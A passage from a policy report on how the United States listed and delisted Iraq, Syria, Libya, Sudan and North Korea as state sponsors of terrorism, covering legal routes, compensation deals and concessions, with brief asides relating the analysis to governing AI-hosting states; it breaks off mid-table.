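Iraq stayed off the list for eight years. In 1985 Representative Howard Berman proposed putting it back, but Secretary of State George Shultz assured him that Iraq had distanced itself from terrorism, and Berman dropped the idea. Later that year men from the Palestine Liberation Front hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* and killed an American passenger. The group's leader, Abu Abbas, later made Baghdad his base. In May 1990 his men attempted a seaborne raid on Israeli beaches. The United States broke off its talks with the Palestine Liberation Organization over the raid but took no action against Iraq.

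Secretary of State James Baker put Iraq back on the list in September 1990, after it invaded Kuwait on 2 August. The invasion did not meet the definition of terrorism in the law requiring the annual terrorism report, but Baker had a separate legal ground because Iraq was harbouring terrorists. Iraq had been doing so for years, and the invasion removed Washington's reason for overlooking it.

Iraq's second removal followed the American invasion. President George W. Bush suspended the legal effects of the listing in May 2003, under the wartime power that the Supreme Court later upheld in *Beaty*, and formally rescinded the designation in the autumn of 2004. *State Department Announces Plan to End Syria's Status as State Sponsor* (2026), an alert from Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that represents victims of state sponsors, dates the removal to the suspension. It quotes the official ground,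 a "fundamental change in leadership and policies of the Government of Iraq", which is the test for the leadership route. The change was not in dispute because American troops had brought it about. According to the alert, the US government then tried to recover frozen Iraqi assets to rebuild the country, which put them out of reach of Americans with claims against the old regime.

### Syria under the Assads

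The United States put Syria on the list on 29 December 1979, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Initiates Process to Rescind Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). It did so because President Hafez al-Assad supported Palestinian armed groups. The clearest case of direct involvement came in 1986, when a man working with Syrian officials tried to put a bomb on an Israeli airliner in London. Britain broke off relations with Syria over the plot.

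After that, the case against Syria rested mostly on hosting. For years the State Department acknowledged in its annual terrorism reports that Syria had not been directly implicated in an attack since 1986, but said it gave several groups safe haven and logistical help. Palestinian groups kept offices in Damascus, and Iranian weapons passed through Syria to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A government can thus stay on the list for decades because of what it lets others do on its territory.

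Syria's case also shows that an alliance with Washington is not always enough for removal. In 1990 Hafez al-Assad sent troops to join the American-led coalition against Iraq, and President George H. W. Bush met him that November, but Syria remained on the list. One reason was that American officials treated removal as something Syria could expect after a peace agreement with Israel. The 1985 law probably mattered too. To remove Syria, Bush would have had to certify that it had supported no terrorism for six months, while the groups were openly running offices in Damascus.

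After Hafez's son Bashar took power, the United States added other sanctions, and the listing became one of several barriers. It tightened restrictions in 2004 and again in 2011, after the civil war began (Greene, 2026, *Trump Moves to Revoke Syria's Designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism*). The Caesar Syria Civilian Protection Act of 2019 also threatened foreign companies that did business with the government. The Assads never gave up the conduct that had put Syria on the list, and the listing ended because rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Sanctions had weakened Syria's economy, but it is hard to credit the terrorism list in particular with his fall.

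### Twenty months of relief

Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the rebels, became Syria's president. His organisation, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), had begun as the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and had broken with al-Qaeda in 2016. Syria was therefore on the state sponsors list while its new rulers were on two other US terrorism lists. HTS was a Foreign Terrorist Organization, a status under immigration law that makes it a crime to support a group, and a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, a status that freezes a group's or person's assets. Washington removed these designations, and its other sanctions on Syria, in stages.

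| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive orders behind the Syria sanctions and orders a review of the terrorism listing |
| 8 July 2025 | The State Department ends HTS's status as a Foreign Terrorist Organization |
| 2 September 2025 | The Commerce Department allows most exports of ordinary, low-technology goods without a licence |
| November 2025 | The State Department removes al-Sharaa's personal terrorist designation; Syria joins the coalition against Islamic State |
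| 18 December 2025 | Congress repeals the Caesar Act |
| 8 July 2026 | Trump notifies Congress that he will rescind Syria's designation |
| 24 August 2026 | The State Department rescinds it and ends HTS's status as a Specially Designated Global Terrorist |

The order of 30 June 2025 (*Providing for the Revocation of Syria Sanctions*, Federal Register, 2025) could not end the terrorism listing, since only the statutory procedure can do that. The listing mattered more as the other sanctions ended. *Rubio makes it official* (Mueller, 2026) reported that a $30,000 sale of Nokia telecoms equipment to Syria's parliament had to wait until June 2026 for an American licence. But Chevron and ConocoPhillips had already signed agreements with the state oil company, probably assuming that the listing would end.

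*Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says the designation may have deterred investors, but also points to weak banks and an uncertain investment climate. The World Bank estimates that reconstruction will cost $216 billion, so removing one legal barrier could only be a start.

### The certification and the route

Trump announced the decision on 8 July 2026, sitting beside al-Sharaa at a NATO summit in Ankara. "He's done a great job," he said. The formal document, the House of Representatives' *Certification of Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026), relies on the removal clauses of all three listing statutes. Those clauses contain both routes, so it is unclear from the citations which one Trump took. The Congressional Research Service identifies it as the six-month route, which has a 45-day wait.

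Trump therefore certified that Syria's government had not supported international terrorism since about 8 January 2026, and that it had given assurances for the future. He did not have to certify a fundamental change in its leadership and policies, although its leadership had plainly changed. He may have preferred this slower route because a claim that a government of former jihadists had fundamentally changed its policies would have been easier to attack than a statement about the previous six months. Waiting also carried little risk, since Congress was unlikely to object.

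The Congressional Research Service suggests there may be questions about whether the arms export statute's procedure for blocking a removal applied to Syria, whose designation rested on the export control law. Congress did not formally disapprove the removal, so nobody had to settle the question.

Courts have already awarded extensive damages to Americans whom Assad's government imprisoned and tortured, and to families of people it killed. Until about 24 February 2027, victims can still bring new lawsuits over acts committed while Syria was listed. Al-Sharaa's government is liable for past and future judgments because Syria remains the same state in law, although the government's members spent years fighting Assad.

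### The end of the HTS designation

The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ended HTS's remaining terrorist designation. While it was in force, an American company that dealt with a Syrian ministry might have been dealing with a blocked group, because HTS's leaders were running the state. The Treasury had issued a general licence to cover such transactions, and revoked it on 24 August because it was no longer needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026).

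The Treasury kept two former HTS affiliates under sanctions by redesignating them on separate grounds, one for supporting al-Qaeda and the other for acting for Hurras al-Din, another group linked to al-Qaeda. Sanctions also remained on Assad, his associates, Islamic State and Iran's allied groups.

Some restrictions on the country also outlasted the listing. Most exports of more advanced goods still needed a licence until the Commerce Department rewrote its rules. Miller & Chevalier also describe a change in the threshold for controlling foreign-made products. The Commerce Department controls a product bound for a listed country if American components make up more than 10 percent of its value, compared with 25 percent for most other countries. Listing a country thus extends American export controls to more foreign-made goods, which would matter for any technology list because they could include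 computing equipment.

### The arguments over Syria's removal

In *Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, Rubio (2026) cited Syria's conduct. It had joined the coalition against Islamic State and had carried out operations against that group, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and groups aligned with Iran. In July he had also cited al-Sharaa's formal assurances. He also argued that removal would help Syria attract investment and recover. The statute makes conduct and assurances a condition of removal, but it has no test for economic benefit.

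On 1 July the Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren and the Republican representative Joe Wilson urged Rubio to remove Syria from the list, in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). They argued that the legal grounds for the listing no longer applied, and that banks would not handle Syrian business because they feared fines and the loss of their regulatory standing. They added that the listing helped China, whose companies were becoming entrenched in Syrian telecoms even though Damascus preferred American and European suppliers. A list that denies a country American AI chips could also help China if Chinese chips were available.

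Critics object first to who governs Syria. Greene notes that the UN and other organisations have accused HTS of torturing and executing detainees. In March 2025, after Assad fell, fighters aligned with the new government took part in massacres of Alawite civilians on the coast. *Syria's Terrorism Delisting Should Not Mean a Free Pass* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, warned against treating removal as the end of scrutiny. Even the lawmakers who wanted Syria off the list had many unmet demands, including broader power-sharing, an end to the Russian military presence and the removal of foreign fighters from leadership positions.

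The legal test covers only support for international terrorism, so most of these complaints, however serious, have no bearing on it. The exception is the complaint about foreign fighters. Thousands of foreign jihadists fought beside HTS, and in June 2025 Washington accepted a plan to absorb about 3,500 of them into the Syrian army. Under the sanctuary wording that lapsed in 2018, critics could have asked whether Syria was knowingly sheltering members of terrorist groups, but Trump did not have to answer that question. Washington and Damascus reply that the fighters are less dangerous under army command than unemployed, which is reasonable but will take years to test.

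Washington may also have asked for something unrelated to terrorism. The Algemeiner's *US Removes Syria From Terrorism Sponsor List, Lifting Major Investment Obstacle* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that Damascus agreed in the talks over the listing to cut its imports of Russian oil drastically. If so, the administration used the listing as leverage in its dispute with Russia. The law does not prevent a President from asking for more than the test requires.

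### Conduct, government and interest

| Decision | Government | Support for terrorism | American interest | Legal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq removed, 1982 | Unchanged | Armed groups still based in Baghdad | Keep Iran from winning the war | None |
| Iraq relisted, 1990 | Unchanged | Much as in earlier years | Force Iraq out of Kuwait | Finding of repeated support |
| Iraq removed, 2004 | Replaced by the American invasion | Ended with Saddam's rule | Rebuild Iraq under a friendly government | Leadership route |
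| Syria removed, 2026 | Replaced by Syrian rebels | None for six months, as Trump certified | Gain a partner against Islamic State and Iran | Six-month route |

In the two decisions about Saddam's Iraq, American interests changed first, and Iraq's conduct hardly affected the timing. In 2004 and 2026 the government changed first. Syria's conduct then changed as well, but some of the conduct Rubio cited in 2026 came after Washington had decided to restore normal relations. Trump announced in May 2025 that he would lift sanctions on Syria and ordered the review of its listing in June, and Syria joined the coalition against Islamic State in November. The later conduct may have been a response to Washington's decision, much as Iraq expelled Abu Nidal only after coming off the list.

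Syria's removal may still have been justified. HTS had fought Islamic State for years before taking power, and the new government had strong reasons of its own to suppress Hezbollah's networks, which had served Assad. The evidence of changed conduct is much better than it was for Iraq in 1982. The same evidence also supports the objection that Syria came off the list too late. For more than 20 months the United States kept penalizing Syria for the acts of a government that no longer existed, although the leadership route seems to have been open.

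## Libya and Sudan: removal in return for payment and policy change

Libya and Sudan both came off the list after they had largely stopped supporting terrorism, and both paid large sums to victims. Libya paid while the ruler who had sponsored the attacks was still in power, whereas in Sudan a new government paid for what the old one had done. The list may have given Washington leverage that changed how these governments behaved. Or they may have changed earlier and for other reasons, and Washington then used the list to collect money and concessions unrelated to terrorism.

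### Libya's attacks and its turn away from them

The Secretary of State listed Libya on 29 December 1979, the same day as Syria. Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, was training and financing militants from several continents. The groups he backed included the Abu Nidal Organization, the Irish Republican Army and West Germany's Red Army Faction, according to *Libya*, a background report for Congress (Blanchard 2006). Qadhafi called this backing legitimate support for peoples seeking self-determination.

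The listing did not stop Libya from sponsoring attacks. In April 1986 Libyan agents bombed La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American troops, killing two soldiers and wounding more than 90. The United States bombed Libya in response. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people, 189 of them Americans. Another bomb brought down a French airliner, UTA flight 772, in September 1989 and killed 170. These attacks are only weak evidence against the list in its present form, because Congress added the arms ban only in 1986 and the general licence requirement only in 1989.

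United Nations sanctions seem to have had more effect. In 1992 the Security Council cut Libya's air links and banned arms sales to it because Qadhafi would not hand over two intelligence agents suspected of the Lockerbie bombing. Blanchard writes that these measures, together with lost oil revenue and travel restrictions on senior officials, put significant pressure on him. He surrendered the agents in 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions. A Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one of them in 2001 and acquitted the other.

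Qadhafi also had his own reasons to turn against some terrorists. Islamist insurgents tried to overthrow him in the 1990s, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Libya obtained the first Interpol warrant for Osama bin Laden, in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, he offered intelligence to the United States. But in 2004 an American activist, Abdurahman Alamoudi, admitted to taking part in a 2003 Libyan plot to kill Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Abdullah.

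### How the Lockerbie settlement worked

The Lockerbie families could sue Libya once Congress created the terrorism exception to sovereign immunity in 1996. Libya hired American lawyers and contested the case, which Iran never did. Pounian's *The Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 Over Lockerbie* describes the talks that began in London and Paris in the autumn of 2001. His firm represented families, so he knew the negotiations well but saw them from one side. Libya refused to pay punitive damages and insisted on tying any payment to the end of sanctions. The families would not settle unless Libya first accepted responsibility.

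In 2002 Libya offered up to $10 million for each of the 270 victims, $2.7 billion in all, in three instalments.

| What released the money | Sum per victim | When it happened | Did Libya pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Security Council lifted UN sanctions | $4 million | 12 September 2003 | Yes |
| The United States lifted specified trade sanctions | $4 million | September 2004 | Yes |
| The United States removed Libya from the list | $2 million | 30 June 2006 | Only under the 2008 claims agreement |

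Representatives of 269 victims accepted the offer. In August 2003 Libya put the whole sum into an escrow account at a Swiss bank and wrote to the Security Council accepting "responsibility for the action of its officials".

The agreement also provided that if the United States did not lift its sanctions within eight months, each family would receive $5 million in total and Libya could take back the remaining $1.35 billion, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Libya seeks sanctions' end with Lockerbie settlement* reported that Libya's foreign minister, Abdel-Rahman Shalqam, had publicly warned that Libya would pay only half unless Washington lifted its sanctions and took Libya off the list.

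Victims usually have an interest in keeping a state on the list, but Libya's offer gave the families a financial reason to want it removed. Each family would receive another $5 million if the United States lifted sanctions and took Libya off the list.

The instalments also roughly indicate how much Libya valued each kind of relief. It offered $2 million per victim for removal from the list, half what it offered for the end of either UN sanctions or American trade sanctions. The sums may partly reflect the order in which the negotiators expected relief to arrive, but they suggest that the list was not Libya's main concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Libya Puts $2.7-Billion Price on Flight 103* (2002) nonetheless described the offer as "a bold attempt to get off the U.S. terrorism list".

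France's experience shows how much Libya's payments depended on the leverage behind the claims. In 1999 France settled with Libya for $33 million, to be shared by the families of the 170 people killed on the UTA flight, or about $194,000 per victim. Dawn reported that France, embarrassed by the size of the Lockerbie settlement, threatened to veto the lifting of UN sanctions until the UTA families got more. In January 2004 Libya agreed to pay $170 million, or $1 million per victim.

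### Weapons and removal

The Lockerbie settlement did not bind the United States, because the families had negotiated it and the government had not signed it. In August 2003 an American official said there was no plan to take Libya off the list, according to Fox News. Four months later Qadhafi announced that Libya would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Libyan officials had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, around the start of the invasion of Iraq, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Fear of attack, the discovery of the shipment and the wish for trade could each have influenced Qadhafi, and their effects are hard to separate.

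President George W. Bush lifted most economic sanctions in September 2004. The remaining restrictions came mostly from the terrorism listing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2006). Libya was still waiting for removal when it refused an eighth extension of the escrow agreement and moved the remaining money, more than $500 million, to its own account at the Swiss bank.

Bush took the six-month route in May 2006 because the other route required a change of leadership and Qadhafi still ruled. Bush's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State on Rescission of Libya's Designation* (2006) certified only what the six-month route requires and did not mention weapons or compensation. The rescission took effect on 30 June, according to a Commerce Department rule in Justia's *Industry and Security Bureau August 31, 2006* (2006).

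The administration gave broader reasons in public. PBS News Hour's *U.S. Restores Diplomatic Ties to Libya* (2006) reported that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice cited Libya's renunciation of terrorism and its "excellent cooperation" since September 2001. Arms Control Today noted that officials also presented restored diplomatic relations as a reward for giving up the weapons, and that a State Department spokesman called Libya a "model" for Iran and North Korea. The legal test covers only help to individuals or groups, so it excluded Libya's own weapons programmes, although these probably mattered more to Washington than anything the test covered.

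### The unpaid instalment

Libya did not pay the last $2 million per victim when it came off the list. On 7 June 2006, during the 45-day notice period, the Senate adopted a resolution without a recorded vote. In the resolution, printed in the Congressional Record as *Conditional Acceptance of Libyan Credentials* (2006), the Senate noted that Libya had missed the payment timeline although all the other conditions "have been satisfied". It declared that the President should not accept a Libyan envoy's credentials without an understanding that Libya would keep working in good faith to resolve the Lockerbie, La Belle and other cases.

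The resolution had no legal force, and once the United States had removed Libya from the list, it could no longer offer the removal that Libya had proposed to pay for.

Libya settled only after Congress increased the pressure through the courts. The January 2008 law that created the present terrorism exception also let plaintiffs use its stronger rules for collecting judgments if they had sued while Libya was listed and their cases were still pending. The Congressional Research Service (2008) warned that plaintiffs might try to seize property connected with companies doing business in Libya. Libya's ambassador called the law "a great setback", and the two governments announced in May that they were negotiating. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Libyan Claims Resolution Act* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that Libya had approached the State Department "in direct response"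 to the provision. Levin had co-sponsored the provision and wanted credit for it, but the timing supports his account.

The two governments signed a claims agreement in Tripoli on 14 August 2008. The Justice Department's *Claims Settlement Agreement* (2014) reproduces the text, which works as follows:

- A fund collects $1.8 billion, of which $1.5 billion goes to the American side and $300 million to the Libyan side.
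- Each government ends the lawsuits in its courts over terrorism or military action before 30 June 2006, and bars new ones.
- Each restores the other's normal immunity before distributing any money to its own claimants.

The $300 million was for Libyan victims, according to the State Department's *U.S-Libya Comprehensive Claims Settlement Agreement* (2008), and the clause on military action covered the American air strikes of 1986. Presenting the deal as a settlement of both sides' claims made it easier for Qadhafi to accept. The agreement did not formally oblige Libya to pay anything, because the text refers only to "contributions" to the fund without naming the contributors. Joe Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, assured colleagues that no American taxpayers' money would go into the fund.

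On 31 October 2008 the Bush administration certified that it had received the $1.5 billion. The money covered the unpaid Lockerbie instalment, the La Belle settlement that Libya had abandoned, and other pending claims. Libya regained its immunity more than two years after it left the list.

### Sudan and its guests

The Secretary of State listed Sudan on 12 August 1993 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2020). Sudan's offence was mainly hosting militants from abroad. Omar al-Bashir had taken power in a coup in 1989, and his Islamist government had opened the country to them. Bin Laden lived there from the early 1990s, running businesses and building up al-Qaeda.

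Sudan expelled bin Laden in 1996 under pressure from the United States and Saudi Arabia. After gunmen tried to kill Egypt's president, the Security Council had also demanded that Sudan stop sheltering terrorists. Bin Laden moved to Afghanistan, where the Taliban gave him more freedom than he had had in Sudan, and al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania two years later. The pressure got him out of Sudan, but he became more dangerous in Afghanistan. An AI developer forced out of one country could copy its software abroad faster than bin Laden could move his followers, although it would still need a large computing facility there.

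The expulsion did not get Sudan off the list. In 1997 President Clinton declared a national emergency over Sudan and imposed much wider sanctions, citing its wars and human rights abuses as well as terrorism.

Sudan became more useful to American intelligence after 2001. The Obama administration described it as a generally cooperative partner against terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sudan's Removal from the State Sponsors of Terrorism List* (2020). In January 2017 Obama began to lift the wider sanctions, citing less military action by the government, better access for aid workers and cooperation on terrorism and regional conflicts. President Trump finished lifting them that October. Sudan stayed on the list, and in November 2018 the State Department said it would consider removal only if Sudan met conditions that included respect for human rights and religious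 freedom, neither of which the listing statutes mention.

### An old listing and a new government

After months of protests, the army overthrew Bashir in April 2019. Abdalla Hamdok, an economist, became prime minister that August in a government shared by civilians and generals. One of his main aims was to get Sudan removed from the list. He told the United Nations that the Sudanese people had never sponsored terrorism, that "those were the acts of the former regime", and that the Sudanese people had resisted that regime.

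He had economic reasons to want it. Sudan's output had fallen from more than $66 billion in 2011 to $33 billion in 2019, and income per person was below $800 a year. The main causes were the loss of most of Sudan's oil when South Sudan became independent in 2011 and the Bashir government's poor management of the economy, but the listing blocked two ways to recover.

The listing stood in the way of debt relief. Sudan owed foreign creditors more than $50 billion, most of it overdue, and could not borrow normally from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank until it dealt with its arrears. The United States, the largest shareholder in both, had to oppose help for a listed country. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts thought a real prospect of clearing the arrears would help Hamdok carry out the unpopular reforms the IMF wanted.

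Most transactions with Sudan had been legal since 2017, but many foreign banks still refused to hold accounts for Sudanese banks or pass on their payments. DW's *US removes Sudan from terror sponsors list* reported that the designation had "severely impeded" foreign investment. The Congressional Research Service expected removal to encourage banks to return, which would help trade, investment and remittances.

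Sudan was on the list for the first 16 of Hamdok's about 26 months in office. In June 2021, six months after its removal, the IMF and the World Bank approved Sudan for debt relief. That October the army's commander, Abdel-Fattah Burhan, overthrew Hamdok, and the debt relief process stalled. An earlier removal might not have saved the civilian government, but it would have given Hamdok more time to show results.

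### The $335 million

Under pressure from Washington, Hamdok's government settled with the victims of attacks in which Bashir's government had been implicated. In early 2020 it paid more than $72 million to the families of sailors killed in al-Qaeda's 2000 bombing of the USS *Cole*. It then agreed to pay $335 million, mainly for the embassy bombings. Bettauer (2023), a former State Department lawyer who worked on international claims, reconstructs the deal from the published documents in *The United States Settles Claims Against Sudan*.

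The $335 million was only about 3 percent of the $10.2 billion in judgments behind *Opati*. Bettauer notes that plaintiffs could not expect to collect the judgments in the United States because the government no longer held any blocked Sudanese assets. In 2016 it had held only $28.8 million, which it released when it eased sanctions the next year. But $335 million was about 1 percent of Sudan's annual national output.

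Sudan paid before the United States acted. It put the money in escrow on 22 October 2020, the White House announced the planned removal the next day, and Trump sent Congress the certification on 26 October. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo signed the rescission on 8 December, and it took effect on 14 December. Trump used the six-month route even though Bashir had fallen, as he later did with Syria after Assad fell. Generals who had served Bashir still shared power in Sudan, which would have made it harder to certify a fundamental change of leadership.

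Sudan paid in advance, so it could not withhold money after leaving the list, as Libya had done with its last instalment. Paying first also shifted some of the risk to Sudan, since only Congress could restore its immunity. Sudan could reclaim the money if Congress did not act within a year. The Sudan Claims Resolution Act became law on 27 December 2020, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced on 31 March 2021 that the United States had received the $335 million.

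The act did not give Sudan the full protection that Libya had received, because Congress let families of victims of the September 2001 attacks continue suing Sudan, which denied any role. Pompeo (2020), in *Enactment of Legal Peace Legislation to Restore Sudan's Sovereign Immunities*, counted this as an achievement. For Sudan, it meant paying for a settlement that left out what could become the largest claims.

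The negotiators also divided the money unequally. Senators Robert Menendez and Chuck Schumer said that naturalised American victims would receive about 90 percent less than those born American. Congress added $150 million of public money to reduce the gap. Sudan had to set up a special commission from which foreign victims could claim $800,000 for a death, $400,000 for an injury and $100,000 for certain relatives. Bettauer found that Americans had been paid by the end of 2022, but found no public information showing that the commission existed.

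Sudan never admitted responsibility for the attacks, and in the agreement it repeated that it had not been involved. The Sudan Embassy's *Sudan and United States Execute Historic Bilateral Agreement* (2020) said Sudan had addressed the claims as part of its effort to normalise relations. Libya, by contrast, accepted responsibility for its officials' actions in its 2003 letter, as the Security Council had required.

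### The link to Israel

The White House announced Sudan's removal on 23 October 2020. The same day, it released details of a call with Trump, Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Sudan's leaders, in which Sudan agreed to begin normalising relations with Israel. Relations with Israel were controversial in Sudan. Burhan had started talks early in 2020, but Hamdok had objected to linking the issue to the terrorism list.

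Several accounts support a political link between Sudan's removal from the list and its agreement with Israel, although Trump's certification covered only terrorism. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that American officials offered inducements for an agreement with Israel, and notes a planned American purchase of $20 million of wheat for Sudan soon afterwards. The Forward's *Trump rescinds Sudan's terrorist status* reported that Sudan insisted on being removed from the list first. *Sudan No Longer Designated as State Sponsor of Terrorism, Impacting Export Restrictions*, by the Washington law firm Wiley, described the rescission as part of a larger agreement that covered both Israel and the payments. In January 2021 Sudan signed the general declaration of the Abraham Accords, the American-backed agreements between Israel and Arab states.

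No one argued that recognising Israel would make Sudan less likely to shelter terrorists. The demand for recognition also weakened the civilian side of the government, because it rewarded Burhan for talks that Hamdok had resisted.

### Leverage or collection

| | When support for terrorism had largely ended | Removal | What the government conceded before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | About 1999, apart from the alleged Saudi plot of 2003 | June 2006 | Two suspects, a statement of responsibility, $8 million per Lockerbie victim, its weapons programmes |
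| Sudan | During the Obama years at the latest | December 2020 | Fewer military offensives, $407 million, an opening to Israel |

In the 2008 debate, Biden called Libya a "powerful demonstration" that diplomacy backed by sanctions and incentives could change a government's behaviour, and he hoped that Iran, North Korea and Syria would see that they too could restore relations. Libya's record supports his argument about sanctions in general. Qadhafi surrendered the suspects under UN sanctions, made his payments conditional on sanctions relief, and gave up his weapons while American sanctions were still in force. In Sudan, Bashir's government reduced its offensives and gave aid workers more access in return for an end to the wider sanctions.

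The evidence that the terrorism list itself changed behaviour is weaker. Libya bombed airliners while it was listed, and it changed course after the UN imposed sanctions. Sudan had been listed for nearly three years when it expelled bin Laden, but the Security Council was then threatening it with further sanctions. In both countries the wider sanctions ended first, and the listing became the main obstacle Washington could still remove. By that point neither government was sponsoring attacks on Americans, so the list could do little more to prevent them. It did give Libya a reason not to return to terrorism, and the Saudi plot is a good argument for having kept Libya listed for some time after its promises of 2003.

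The record after the conduct had changed is mostly consistent with Washington using the list to obtain payment and other concessions. American officials had known for years that Sudan was cooperating against terrorism, and a President could have certified the change much earlier, but they kept adding conditions. The demand for money did not begin with Trump. Crowell & Moring, a law firm for the embassy victims, quoted a relative who said the commitment to compensation went back through the Obama administration to the Bush administration.

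Collecting compensation is easier to defend than the demand over Israel. The victims had suffered from the conduct for which the United States had listed these states, and Bettauer notes that Washington often negotiates lump-sum settlements when it normalises relations, as it did with China and Vietnam. Compensation also gave families some money from states whose assets they could not reach. Sudan's payment is harder to justify because it came from the people who had overthrown those responsible. Libya's disarmament falls in between, because it had nothing to do with the legal test but reduced a serious danger.

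Adding conditions also makes the list less effective for its original purpose. A government is more likely to stop sheltering a dangerous group if it believes that doing so will end the penalties. Sudan expelled bin Laden in 1996 but remained on the list for another 24 years, which gives other hosts little reason to expect a quick reward. If an AI host state shut down a dangerous project and then learned that removal also depended on a trade concession or a vote at the United Nations, the next host would have less reason to comply.

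## North Korea: removal as a concession in nuclear talks

The United States took North Korea off the list in October 2008 to save an agreement on the country's nuclear programme, but the agreement broke down about two months later. The bargain had almost nothing to do with terrorism. Washington later made an unrelated request of Sudan too, asking it to open relations with Israel, but Sudan had already spent years cooperating against terrorism.

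### Two decades on the list

On 29 November 1987 a bomb destroyed Korean Air flight 858, a South Korean airliner flying from Baghdad to Seoul, and killed all 115 people on board. Two North Korean agents had planted it, and one survived and confessed. Secretary of State George Shultz added North Korea to the list on 20 January 1988.

For years the State Department wrote in its annual terrorism reports that North Korea was not known to have sponsored a terrorist act since 1987. It kept the country on the list for other reasons, which the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea* (2015) sets out. North Korea had abducted Japanese citizens in the 1970s and 1980s, and it still sheltered members of the Japanese Red Army who had hijacked an airliner in 1970. The department also cited ties to terrorist groups, a lack of cooperation against terrorism, and an ability to make weapons of mass destruction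 that terrorists might obtain. Several of these reasons have little to do with the legal test. For example, a government can refuse to cooperate against terrorism without supporting it.

North Korea began asking for removal in 2000, during talks about its missiles. According to *North Korea* (Manyin, 2010), the Clinton administration reportedly wanted it to renounce terrorism in writing, show that it had committed none for six months, join international agreements against terrorism and address its past support. The law required only the first two. Michael Sheehan, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, told the Senate that a country might leave the list in stages, moving first to a separate list of governments "not fully cooperating" against terrorism, which brings only a ban on arms sales. The talks lapsed before anyone tried this with North Korea.

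Japan was the main obstacle to removal. It urged Washington to keep North Korea on the list until Pyongyang accounted for its abductions of Japanese citizens, and both Clinton and George W. Bush made progress on the issue a condition of removal. In September 2002 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-il, admitted to 13 abductions and said that eight of the victims had died. The other five went home, but Japan doubted his account of the dead. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Washington had strategic reasons to insist on the issue. American officials expected Japanese aid to pay for much of any settlement with North Korea, and they did not want Japan to compromise over weapons to recover its citizens.

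### The bargain of 2007

The United States, North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan and Russia began the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme in 2003. North Korea again asked to come off the list, and the Bush administration refused to discuss it until North Korea had acted on its nuclear programme. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the administration offered removal as part of a deal.

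The parties agreed to proceed by "action for action", with each side taking steps in response to the other's. In February 2007 North Korea promised to shut down its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where it made plutonium, and the United States promised to "begin the process" of removing it from the list. The text is in *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2007).

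In October 2007 the parties agreed that North Korea would disable three facilities at Yongbyon and provide a "complete and correct declaration of all its nuclear programs" by 31 December. The United States would fulfil its commitments in parallel, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). North Korea would receive aid worth up to a million tons of heavy fuel oil.

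North Korea missed the deadline for the declaration. It did not want to disclose its uranium enrichment or its dealings with Syria. In September 2007, Israel had bombed a Syrian reactor that Washington concluded North Korea was helping to build. Manyin writes that the Bush administration reduced its demands to information on parts of the plutonium programme. The declaration that North Korea gave China on 26 June 2008 did not cover its nuclear weapons, which American negotiators left for a later phase, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Delivers Nuclear Declaration*.

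The same day, Bush notified Congress that he intended to remove North Korea from the list in 45 days. He also ended restrictions that had applied to North Korea since the Korean War under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law. In remarks the White House published as *President Bush Discusses North Korea* (2008), he said the two steps would have "little impact" on North Korea's isolation because so many other sanctions remained.

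Bush used the six-month route because the other route required a change in leadership, and Kim was still in power. The State Department's counterterrorism coordinator had said in January that North Korea seemed to meet the test even though the abductions were unresolved. The nuclear agreement was new, but by the department's own account of North Korea's record, a President could have made much the same certification in almost any year since the late 1980s.

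Critics doubted that North Korea had stopped supporting terrorists. Manyin describes press reports that it had trained members of Hezbollah and helped the group build tunnels in southern Lebanon. Most of these reports cite unnamed intelligence sources. Most also describe events before 2007, so they do not contradict a certification that covered only six months. North Korea's help with the Syrian reactor did not count as support for terrorists because it went to a government. It was also unclear whether merely sheltering the four 1970 hijackers made North Korea a sanctuary under the wording then in force.

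### Verification, rescission and breakdown

Congress did not block the removal, but Bush let the notice period end in August without acting. The State Department (2008) had said that the removal would take effect only after the six parties had agreed on how to verify the declaration and had begun verifying it. In July the United States had asked for access to any site in the country. North Korea rejected this, stopped disabling Yongbyon and said it would restart the plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

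Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Hill went to Pyongyang in early October and came back with a narrower deal. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice rescinded the designation on 11 October 2008. The Congressional Research Service also gives 26 June as the date of removal, but that was the day of Bush's notice. Officials explained the terms in the State Department's *Briefing on North Korea With Special Envoy for the Six-Party Talks* (2008).

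| | What Washington wanted in the summer | What it had on 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Full access on request | Access only if North Korea consented |
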